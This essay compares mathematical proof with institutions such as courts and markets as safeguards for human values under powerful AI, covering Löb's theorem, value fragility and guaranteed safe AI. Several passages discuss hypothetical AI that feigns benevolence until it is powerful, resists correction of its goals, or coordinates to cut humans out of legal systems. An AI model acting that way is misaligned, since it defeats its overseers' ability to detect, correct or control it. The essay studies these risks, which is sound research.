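# Formal Guarantees and Distributed Institutions as Ways to Preserve Human Values under Transformative Technology

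## What each side proposes and what counts as preserving human values

People who expect technology to change the world radically, especially through machines more capable than any person, disagree about how to preserve human values. Some want to prove mathematically, before a powerful system runs, that it will behave as it should. Others would rely on law, property, markets and divided power, which already let people with clashing values live side by side. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued for the first approach, and the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Mark Miller for the second.

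Suppose machines far more capable than people run most of an economy, and hardly anyone will pay for human work. People still want to stay alive, keep what they own and have some say in what happens next. Someone on Yudkowsky's side would ask what the machines are trying to achieve, and would want proof, before any machine became powerful, that its aims would stay in line with human ones however often it rewrote its own code. Someone on Hanson's side would ask which laws govern the machines. In a 2008 blog exchange, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson guesses that future beings would enforce limited property rights, to land or sunlight for instance, just to keep the peace among themselves. Even unproductive survivors from an earlier age would then receive a tiny fraction of a vast income, which he thinks would be plenty to live on.

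### A proof and its specification

Formal verification produces a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. The specification states exactly what the system must or must not do. *Case Study*, part of the tutorial for F*, a programming language designed for proofs about programs, goes through a small example, a routine that sorts a list of numbers.

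An obvious specification is that the output must be in increasing order. Unfortunately a program that throws every number away and returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The tutorial therefore asks for more. For every list $l$,

$$\text{sorted}(\text{sort}(l)) \;\wedge\; \forall i\,\big(i \in l \Leftrightarrow i \in \text{sort}(l)\big)$$

In words, the output is in order, and a number appears in the output exactly when it appears in the input.

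The routine is quicksort. It takes the first number as a pivot, separates the rest into numbers smaller than the pivot and numbers at least as large, sorts each part in the same way, and puts the pivot back between them. The proof follows the same steps. Both parts are shorter than the original list, so the proof can assume the claim for them and build up to the full list, a method called induction. It must then show that two sorted parts with the pivot between them form a sorted list, and that every number in the input appears in the output. A proof is machine-checked when a small trusted program verifies every step.

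Now suppose the list contains payments due of 50, 20 and 50. A routine that returned 20, 50 would satisfy the specification, because the output is in order and both numbers appear in it, but one creditor would go unpaid. Quicksort does not lose the duplicate, but a routine that did could have an equally valid proof. The tutorial describes its specification as "intentionally a bit weak" and then gives a stronger one, which requires each number to occur as many times in the output as in the input. More care with the proof would not have exposed the gap, because the proof contained no mistake. A person had to notice that the specification fell short of what people who sort payments want. Even the stronger version doesn't limit how long the routine may take.

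Every proof also depends on assumptions. The quicksort proof assumes correct hardware and a sound proof checker, and because F* passes many steps to an automatic solver, anyone relying on the result is trusting that solver too. A proof about a machine that acts in the world makes a much larger assumption, that its world model (a mathematical description of how the machine's actions affect its surroundings) is accurate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces the proof. The paper acknowledges that a rule such as "never take an action that may plausibly harm a human" would need formal definitions of harm and causation, neither of which is easy to formalise in general. Nobody knows how many clauses a definition of harm would need, whereas one extra clause could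 close the gap in the sorting routine.

### Two auditors and a court

Distributed institutions are markets, courts, property, constitutions and rival organisations that limit one another without a single controller. For example, every year two auditors from separate firms check the books of a company that holds other people's savings. Either auditor can take a discrepancy to a court, which can freeze the company's accounts and fine an auditor who signed false books. One depositor may be saving for a church and another for a casino, and nobody has to decide which is the better use of money. The auditors need not be especially virtuous, provided each gains more by exposing fraud than by keeping quiet.

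If two auditors each miss a given fraud one time in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same calculation to redundant safety components: two that each fail at most once in $n$ trials will fail together at most once in $n^2$. Both calculations depend on independence. If both auditors rely on the same forged bank statement, they will tend to miss the fraud together, and a third auditor reading the same statement would add almost nothing. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The arrangement also needs a court that can make the company obey, and it is far from obvious that a human court could control a company of machines much more capable than its judges.

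Miller and his co-authors Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann apply the auditors' logic to a whole civilisation. They work with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to support high-impact technologies. In their Foresight Institute book chapter, *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, they hope that new artificial intelligences will join a framework in which participants hold one another in check. Each participant must be a small player among many, so that it has reason to uphold the framework as its way of getting others to help with its own goals.

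### Three meanings of preservation

Both sides say they want to preserve human values, and they often mean different things by it.

Preserving human values can mean fixing their content, so that whatever shapes the future wants what humans want. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human value has many parts and that losing a single one could make the future worthless. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He still expects a future very different from the present if things go right, with a galactic civilisation full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share.

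Preserving human values can also mean keeping people alive and free to pursue their own aims. On this view, each person's ability to live well by their own standards matters far more than what fills the rest of the universe. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann address the worry that human skills may come to have little or no economic value. They suggest a gradual, one-time distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. This would give people something to live on and bargain with, without anyone having to settle what human values are.

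Preserving human values can also mean preserving the process by which they change. A society that had permanently fixed its values in 1700 would have kept its tolerance of slavery. In the blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wants institutions that keep a plurality of values and leave room for moral progress. MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people can debate what is good before anything becomes permanent.

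In one possible future, humans own a comfortable part of the solar system while machines fill the rest with activity that no human would find worthwhile. Someone who cares about the survival and freedom of persons would think this future had gone well, but someone who cares about the content of values would think almost everything had been lost. Learning more facts about that future would not resolve their disagreement.

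In December 2008, Yudkowsky questioned Hanson's claim that, as humanity's inheritance of ideas and habits accumulated, "our beliefs and values should continue to change." He asked whether Hanson would regard any change as a disaster, and what good Hanson expected from a future in which almost no one valued that good for itself. Hanson replied with an example of a change he could accept. "Ems", human minds copied into computers, might be only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them lived on. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not strike him as terrible. Hanson was describing a process of change and finding its results tolerable, while Yudkowsky was asking what would remain of the values themselves.

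Hanson and MacAskill also have different processes in mind. Hanson attributes past changes in values to competition, which nobody steers. Such changes are value drift, a gradual change in what a system or society aims at that no one chose as a whole. MacAskill wants change that people have argued over and can endorse. Anyone who proposes to keep "the process" has to say which of the two they mean.

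Yudkowsky's proposal also does not fit neatly under fixing content. He argued that programmers should have a machine work out what humanity would agree on after reflection and adopt that, rather than write their own favourite ideals into it. The guarantees would have to be strong enough to survive a billion successive changes to the machine's own code. Its aims would therefore be permanent, but their content would come from human reflection. Hanson answered that a preference for what a certain procedure selects is still somebody's preference, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under it as an act of war. I think clarifying what each side means by preserving values removes a fair amount of the quarrel, but it leaves the question of who may start such a procedure on everyone else's behalf.

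### One power or many

The rest of the disagreement is largely about forecasts. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. In a multipolar world, several powers remain and none can overrule the rest.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent system that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Courts and markets could flourish inside a singleton for as long as it allowed them to, and rival powers in a multipolar world could use proofs to check each other's machines. In this debate, proof is associated with a single power and institutions with many because of how fast, and in how few hands, each side expects the change to come, not because either pairing is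 logically necessary.

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected that one AI would become able to improve its own design, with each improvement helping it make the next, until it had surpassed every competitor. He thought this could take a week, but said his argument would hold equally well if it took two years. If his forecast is right, the auditors and the court could no longer restrain the AI, and the outcome would depend entirely on the aims it started with. The main attraction of proof is that it could provide a safeguard before the AI starts improving itself.

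Hanson thought growth of that kind was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could be used to build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a team to do this, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became dominant, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI advances in the same way, with ideas leaking between competitors, no single machine's values will decide the future. Institutions will then have time to notice problems, and a proof about one system will cover only a small part of the economy.

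Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed even about what a two-year rise would allow. Hanson thought that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

A slow and widely shared advance would not have completely reassured Yudkowsky. He feared that AIs able to inspect their advisers' source code would coordinate easily enough "to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems." Miller's side sees danger in even the prospect of a singleton. Foresight Institute points out that a nuclear-armed state has a reason to strike first if it believes, even falsely, that a rival is about to gain control of the world.

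### The exchange since 2008

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on their shared blog in November and December 2008, and again in person in 2011. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argued for decentralised approaches in a paper from around 2017 and later in a book. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro revived the case for proof in 2023. In 2024 they joined David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in setting out guaranteed safe AI.

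Yudkowsky and Miller talked for four hours in 2025 on Foresight Institute Radio's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*. By then Yudkowsky was advocating an international treaty to ban building superintelligence. According to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller objected that such a pause would increase the chance of a singleton, which he regards as the greatest danger. Researchers have studied trading and bargaining between software agents since the 1990s, and their work since 2025 includes markets of agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

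The two sides mostly offered each other arguments, which can establish what follows from a forecast but rarely whether the forecast is right. Other evidence is now available. Engineers have built and used formally verified systems for long enough to learn how they fail. Constitutions, courts and markets have existed for centuries, but only among human beings of roughly equal ability. Experiments with language-model agents are recent and small, but they do involve machines.

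## The argument that values need proof

Yudkowsky's case for proof begins with a machine that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that such a machine might need to make a million changes to itself, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. They worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Pieced together from this paper and Yudkowsky's other writing, the argument has four premises:

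- A machine that rewrites itself many times will keep human values only if its goals survive every rewrite.
- A small error in those goals could lose most of what people care about.
- Testing cannot show how the machine will behave in situations that nobody could set up beforehand.
- A machine-checked proof is as reliable at ten billion steps as at ten.

If all of this is true, anyone who builds such a machine should prove, before switching it on, that it will keep the right goals, though such a proof may not be possible.

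Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine offering Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. They expect a machine to preserve most goals for the same reason, provided that it correctly predicts what each rewrite of itself will do. The danger is that a machine could predict wrongly, acquire a different goal by accident, and then protect that goal just as firmly.

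They also limit what a proof would have to cover, hoping for guarantees about what a machine is trying to do rather than about outcomes. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. A machine whose tactic fails can revise its picture of the world and try again, but it can't recover from rewriting itself in a way that corrupts its goals. Fortunately, the rewriting happens inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the world outside.

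### Why a small error might matter

*Value is Fragile* gives other examples besides the mind without boredom. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. It would produce the feelings without the discoveries or the help. Another mind values everything humans do except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last mind is possible. He thinks more than one such omission would be ruinous, but not that every one would be. He has compared the problem to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you meant to call.

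The harm done by leaving out one part of human value depends on how the parts combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1, and a machine ignores one part, which scores 0, but achieves a score of 1 on each of the others. If the worth of a future is the average of the scores, the machine still achieves 90% of what is possible. If worth is the product of the scores, it achieves nothing. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because the product seems closer to the truth in each of them, but they don't show that most parts of human value combine this way.

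### What testing misses and what proof adds

Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an unsafe machine might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since people would otherwise shut it down. Even a machine that wasn't deceiving anyone would eventually face circumstances its testers couldn't reproduce. For example, testers can't safely give it a real opportunity to overpower everyone and watch what it does.

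In a later online exchange, Yudkowsky supposed that two dozen things change between the stage when people can survive a machine's failures and the stage when they can't. Careful engineers might see early signs of twelve and imagine six more, leaving six they would miss. A critic answered that two situations can differ without differing in ways that matter, as when a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But the critic accepted that tests are poor evidence about a machine that is working against its testers. The premise is therefore considerably stronger for machines that deceive than for machines that merely make mistakes.

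In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book, Yudkowsky (2007) used chip design as an example of an alternative to testing. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove the design correct in advance. People guide the proof and a program verifies each step. Both are needed because a person reading ten billion steps would be too likely to miss an error, and the automatic provers of the time could not design and prove a whole chip unaided. An advanced AI might be able to both invent large designs and check them with extreme reliability. He thought this was one way it could stay knowably stable in its goals as it rewrote itself many times.

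The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is. Chip designers can write a specification for a multiplier because they know what it should output for every pair of numbers, but nobody has written a specification for human values. A long chain of checked deductions is as reliable as a short one, but a false assumption undermines a proof of any length. Cryptographers still expect attacks that their security proofs don't cover.

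### How small risks add up

Suppose every rewrite has the same independent chance $p$ of corrupting the machine's goals, and that nothing ever repairs them. The probability that the goals survive $n$ rewrites is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p = 0.0001$, each rewrite has a 99.99% chance of preserving the goals, but the chance that they survive 10,000 rewrites is only about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a $p$ of about one in a million. Over the million rewrites that Yudkowsky and colleagues had in mind, a 99% chance requires a $p$ of about one in a hundred million.

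Ordinary testing can't easily establish numbers that small. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trial rewrites without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the rewrites the machine later makes for itself.

The calculation assumes that the rewrites fail independently, and proof is supposed to help by replacing their separate risks with a shared one. Suppose one program checks every rewrite, with a 1% chance that the program or its assumptions contain a fatal flaw. If they are sound, every rewrite it approves is safe, so the goals survive with a probability of at least 99%, whether there are ten rewrites or a billion. Shared risk was a weakness for the two auditors because only one of them had to catch the fraud, but it is an advantage here because every rewrite has to succeed. Yudkowsky has said roughly that he wanted to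 avoid a separate chance of disaster at each step, and he never claimed that the total risk would be zero.

The total chance of failure could also stay low without proof, if the chance at each rewrite shrank fast enough. If it were 1% at the first rewrite, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on, the total would stay below 2% forever. This could happen if each version of the machine were much better than the last at checking its own work. But a cleverer machine may also attempt more ambitious rewrites, and it's hard to see why the checking should reliably improve faster than the difficulty grows.

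Another suggestion, from probability theory, is to score the condition of the machine's goals from 0, meaning permanently lost, to 1. If the expected score after each rewrite is never lower than the current score, the scores form a submartingale. Because the score can't exceed 1, the probability that it stays above 0 is at least as large as its expected value, so a machine that starts at 0.99 would have at least a 99% chance of never losing its goals. The mathematics is correct, but nobody has explained how to measure such a score or stop it from falling on average, so the suggestion mostly restates the problem.

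The assumption that nobody corrects errors is at least as important. Suppose that $p$ is still 0.0001, and that whenever the goals are wrong there is a chance $c$ of repairing them at each step. In the long run the goals are right for a fraction

$$\frac{c}{p+c}$$

of the time. If $c$ is only 0.01, that comes to about 99%, however many rewrites there are. A modest ability to repair goals changes the 37% result completely.

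Yudkowsky would object to treating $c$ as a constant. A machine with the wrong goals has the same reason to resist correction that Gandhi has to refuse the pill, and if it is powerful enough to succeed, $c$ falls to almost zero. In *Value is Fragile* he writes that once the physical basis of human values is gone, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back." The compounding calculation is therefore most relevant to machines that people can no longer correct, and it greatly overstates the danger from those they still can.

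### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to work out mathematically how a machine could approve its own replacement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* models an agent that approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward version ran into an obstacle, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

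Let $T$ be a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe, and it is considering building a smarter successor that would follow the same rule. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since it would gain little by building a successor whose decisions it could all predict. It would instead like to argue that the successor will be safe because the successor will act only on proofs in $T$, and whatever $T$ proves is true. This argument requires $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ on which the successor might rely.

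By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only when it can already prove $\varphi$. If $T$ could prove this implication for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can't trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

The proof uses self-reference to build a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". If $T$ proves $\psi$, it can also prove that it has done so, and together these give a proof of $\varphi$. This reasoning can be carried out in $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $T$ proves $\psi$, can then prove $\Box\psi$, and therefore proves $\varphi$.

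Löb's theorem still allows an agent to examine a particular successor's code and prove a particular fact about it, as the F* tutorial does for quicksort. The agent can demand a separate safety proof for each rewrite, though it will then reject some rewrites that are safe but not provably so. It can also trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But then each generation must be logically weaker than its parent, even though the goal is self-improvement.

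### Partial answers

One way to avoid the obstacle is to restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers allowing a second agent to think but not to act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting parts of the source code off limits. Another way is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agency rest, become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

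Other researchers worked with probabilities instead of certainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) found an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, often long before it can prove or refute them. They describe these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. The central requirement, roughly, is that no trading strategy a computer can run efficiently should make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

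An algorithm that meets this requirement learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Very roughly, if it learns that it will later consider a statement more than 90% likely, it should already consider it about 90% likely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this works only when the algorithm has limited-precision access to its future beliefs, because exact access would allow paradoxes. One example is a statement that its own price tomorrow will be below 50 cents. If tomorrow's price is 40 cents, the statement is true and its shares are too cheap. If the price is 60 cents, the statement is false and its shares are too expensive. When the algorithm can see the price only approximately, it can settle very close to 50 cents without contradiction.

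Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't make decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might be. The self-trust it achieves also concerns beliefs rather than goals, so a machine could correctly predict that its mathematical beliefs will improve over the next year and still have no guarantee about what its goals will be.

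Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, dealt with decisions more directly. They started from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketched conditions under which an agent has no motive to modify itself. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its entire plan of action in one computation, and its reward depends only on its outward behaviour. Any plan that includes self-modification then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this unsatisfying because no powerful agent could feasibly plan everything at once.

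For agents that choose one action at a time, Demski and colleagues had to assume that an agent's separate choices never work against each other. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and go on to try narrower ones. Their formal model also assumes that every self-modification succeeds. The theorems therefore cover an agent's *motive* for changing its goals, which the Gandhi example already suggested would be weak. They don't cover accidental corruption, which $p$ measures in the compounding calculation.

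### Machines without a written goal

The design Yudkowsky had in mind in 2010 has an identifiable goal, so a proof could at least refer to it. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well, and nobody writes down a goal. If such a network has goals, they are in those numbers, and researchers can't yet extract them as a statement precise enough to prove anything about. Critics made a version of this objection more than a decade ago, pointing out that nearly all machine learning is already a kind of self-modification and that human minds don't divide neatly into a part that thinks and a part that holds the goals.

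Yudkowsky replied that proof was an obvious place to start on the problem of lasting guarantees. He accepted that the eventual solution might not use theorems, though he thought it would probably share some properties with logic. He also said that neither he nor his critics knew how to make a "self-modifying heuristic soup" safe as it rapidly improved itself.

The second reply is that the objection is correct but supports a different conclusion. Being unable to state a neural network's goals doesn't make those goals any safer, and it doesn't affect the premises about rewriting and fragility. But it seriously weakens the proposed remedy, because someone could accept every premise and still have nothing to offer the companies that are training neural networks now. The more limited kinds of proof that might apply to such systems mostly concern their behavior and don't establish what their goals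 are.

### Whether values are as fragile as that

*On the fragility of values*, a blog post, distinguishes errors made while defining values from small errors added to a complete definition. Let $U$ measure everything people care about, and suppose that a machine maximises $U + W$, where $W$ is an error that is always between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be the future the machine chooses and $y$ the future that people would have liked best. Since the machine ranks $x$ at least as highly as $y$,

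$$U(y) - U(x) \le W(x) - W(y) \le 1$$

People lose at most one unit, which they will barely notice if the best future is worth thousands. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone is still defining them, but fairly robust once they are fully defined.

This gives some hope to people who want machines to learn values rather than have them programmed by hand. A person writing a list might forget boredom altogether, while a machine that learned from an enormous range of human behaviour would be more likely to include everything, though with many small inaccuracies. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves suggested that a machine might learn human values by observing people, asking them questions and even scanning their brains.

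But $W$ has to be small for every future the machine could bring about, including futures unlike anything in its training. A powerful machine searching for the highest value of $U + W$ will tend to find the places where $W$ is unusually large. Broad learning makes it less likely that a whole part of value goes missing, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that $W$ stays small everywhere, and tests on familiar cases can't guarantee it either. The fragility thesis seems to depend mainly on whether the errors stay small in unfamiliar futures, which philosophical examples can't settle.

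A commenter on the post objected that things can be plentiful without anyone aiming at them. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, though nobody is trying to maximise it. Autonomy might likewise survive because it is useful, even among machines that don't value it for its own sake. Yudkowsky had already considered this possibility for boredom. An efficient machine would explore only until further exploration stopped being useful, then repeat the best option it had found. On his view, usefulness would preserve some novelty, but less than people want. Hanson's rival picture, in which later generations inherit some values and change others, doesn't depend on usefulness preserving every value, because he is willing to let some go.

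### From proof to a ban

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that a global treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because of the benefits and competitive advantages AI offered. They mainly promoted what they called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose benevolent motivations stay stable as it improves itself.

By 2021 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant asked whether his outlook was grim mainly for technical or for social reasons. He answered "technical difficulties". He said that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building a lethal AI three months or two years later, and that he saw "no obvious winnable position". The participant replied that this sounded like a coordination failure too, since humanity as a whole could choose not to build such an AI.

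Yudkowsky now treats that choice as the one worth fighting for. In 2025 he and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down. He said anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death."

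That November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would halt development until people can build superintelligence safely. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, justifies the halt on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI, which once published theorems about self-trust, now also publishes policy work, such as a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance, updated in October 2026.

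Yudkowsky reached this position because he lost confidence that anyone would find a technical solution in time. He still thinks that goals are not robust and that testing is not enough. The change is awkward for him, because a ban depends on governments, inspectors and law to restrain a technology whose advantages he once expected to defeat any treaty. It also exposes him to the objection about a singleton that Miller raised in their 2025 conversation.

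Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the legal prohibitions and verification measures in their draft agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them today. In the July 2026 version, they warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

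## Guaranteed safe AI and what its proofs would cover

While MIRI turned from theorems towards a treaty, other researchers continued to pursue proofs. Yudkowsky had wanted to prove what a machine is trying to do, whereas the proposal known as guaranteed safe AI is to prove what a machine's outputs would do to the world, and to let no output take effect without such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this can work even if nobody understands the AI that produced the output. This avoids having to read a neural network's goals, which researchers can't do, but requires somebody to describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics.

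Suppose an AI system runs a DNA synthesis machine, and its owner wants a proof that the machine will never make a dangerous pathogen. The machine takes a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T and builds the matching molecule. Researchers need these machines to develop medicines, but someone could also use one to start making a virus.

### World model, specification and verifier

The world model describes what might happen after each action. For the DNA machine, an action is an instruction to the pumps, and the result is a molecule that may later affect people. The model uses probabilities for unknowns where people can estimate them, and otherwise gives a set of possibilities, all of which the proof has to cover. For example, customers might order anything, so the model allows for any order instead of predicting which ones they will place.

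The safety specification gives the AI system a score between 0 and 1 within that model, such as the probability that no dangerous pathogen ever comes out. The verifier works out the score, or a range that contains it. The owner's requirement is then

$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [1-\delta,\; 1]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose each action based on what it has seen and done so far. $m$ is the world model, $\psi$ is the specification, and $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ is the verifier's range of possible scores. $\delta$ is the largest acceptable risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public set through deliberation.

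The result holds only relative to the model $m$. Suppose the proof shows that the system always meets its specification in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. The risks compound as they did for a machine's rewrites, so the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000 and the machine fills 10,000 orders, this is about 90%. This calculation assumes that errors in the model occur by chance, but someone looking for a weapon would search for orders that the model gets wrong, and might find one quickly.

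### Weaker and stronger versions

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row of this table don't correspond to each other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
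| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against their own | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomised details |
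| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Automated attacks that use only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and humans audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
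| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failure seems likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same search, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough when there is a formal proof, because people can trust a short proof checker without reading the proof.

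A system can use different levels for different tasks. The DNA machine's owner might require its software to behave correctly whatever anyone orders, which needs no world model, but accept a much weaker model of what its products do in a human body. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to predict those effects, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

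### A rule for the DNA machine

A plausible specification uses a list $L$ of dangerous sequences. For every sequence $x$,

$$\text{make}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\exists\, \ell \in L \;\; \text{match}(x, \ell)$$

Under this rule, the machine makes a sequence only if it doesn't match anything on the list. A machine that makes nothing satisfies the rule, just as a program that returned an empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting, so the owner would also require the machine to fill every order that doesn't match.

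A competent team could probably prove both clauses for the control program today, because comparing strings of letters is ordinary computing. But the proof would protect people only if several other things were true:

- The list contains every sequence that matters. It won't contain a pathogen that someone discovers or designs next year. The rule for matching must also be right, since a strict one would miss close relatives of a listed pathogen and a loose one would block harmless research.
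- The sensors are accurate. The program checks a string of letters, and the owner is relying on instruments to confirm that the molecule in the tube has the same sequence and that nobody has opened the case.
- The hardware runs the program as written. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until neighbouring cells change their contents. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have defeated some formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware underneath.
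- Unlisted sequences are harmless, both alone and in combination with whatever else the buyer has.

The proof also applies to only one machine. In 2024 Omohundro complained that anyone could buy a synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what it would make. One owner's proof does little good while others can buy uncontrolled machines, so the proposal needs a law that covers every synthesis machine.

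Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a far more ambitious version, in which an AI "bioengineering agent" would check that the risk of harmful applications from any given sequence stays below a conservative limit. It wouldn't need a list of known pathogens, but its world model would have to capture how molecular structure relates to disease. Much of the disagreement about guaranteed safe AI comes from people having different versions in mind.

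### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They propose that powerful software should carry a proof of its safety, and that hardware should run only software that has one. Before a physical action, secure chips would check that it complied with a formal rule called a provable contract.

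Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to terrorists who want to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design program would release only designs that were provably safe for humans. The synthesis machine and the drones meant to disperse the virus wouldn't operate without a safety proof. Society would agree on the standards, much as it does for new drugs, but machines would enforce them. This is meant to make violations physically impossible, whereas the auditors in the earlier example follow the rules because a court can fine them.

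Their main argument is that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. Tests can reveal flaws but can't show that there are none, and an intelligent adversary will look for the ones that testers missed. A system might be safe without a proof, but people would then have to rely on evidence that an adversary could fake. This is a good reason to want proofs wherever attackers are capable and a single failure would be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that the proofs people need are possible.

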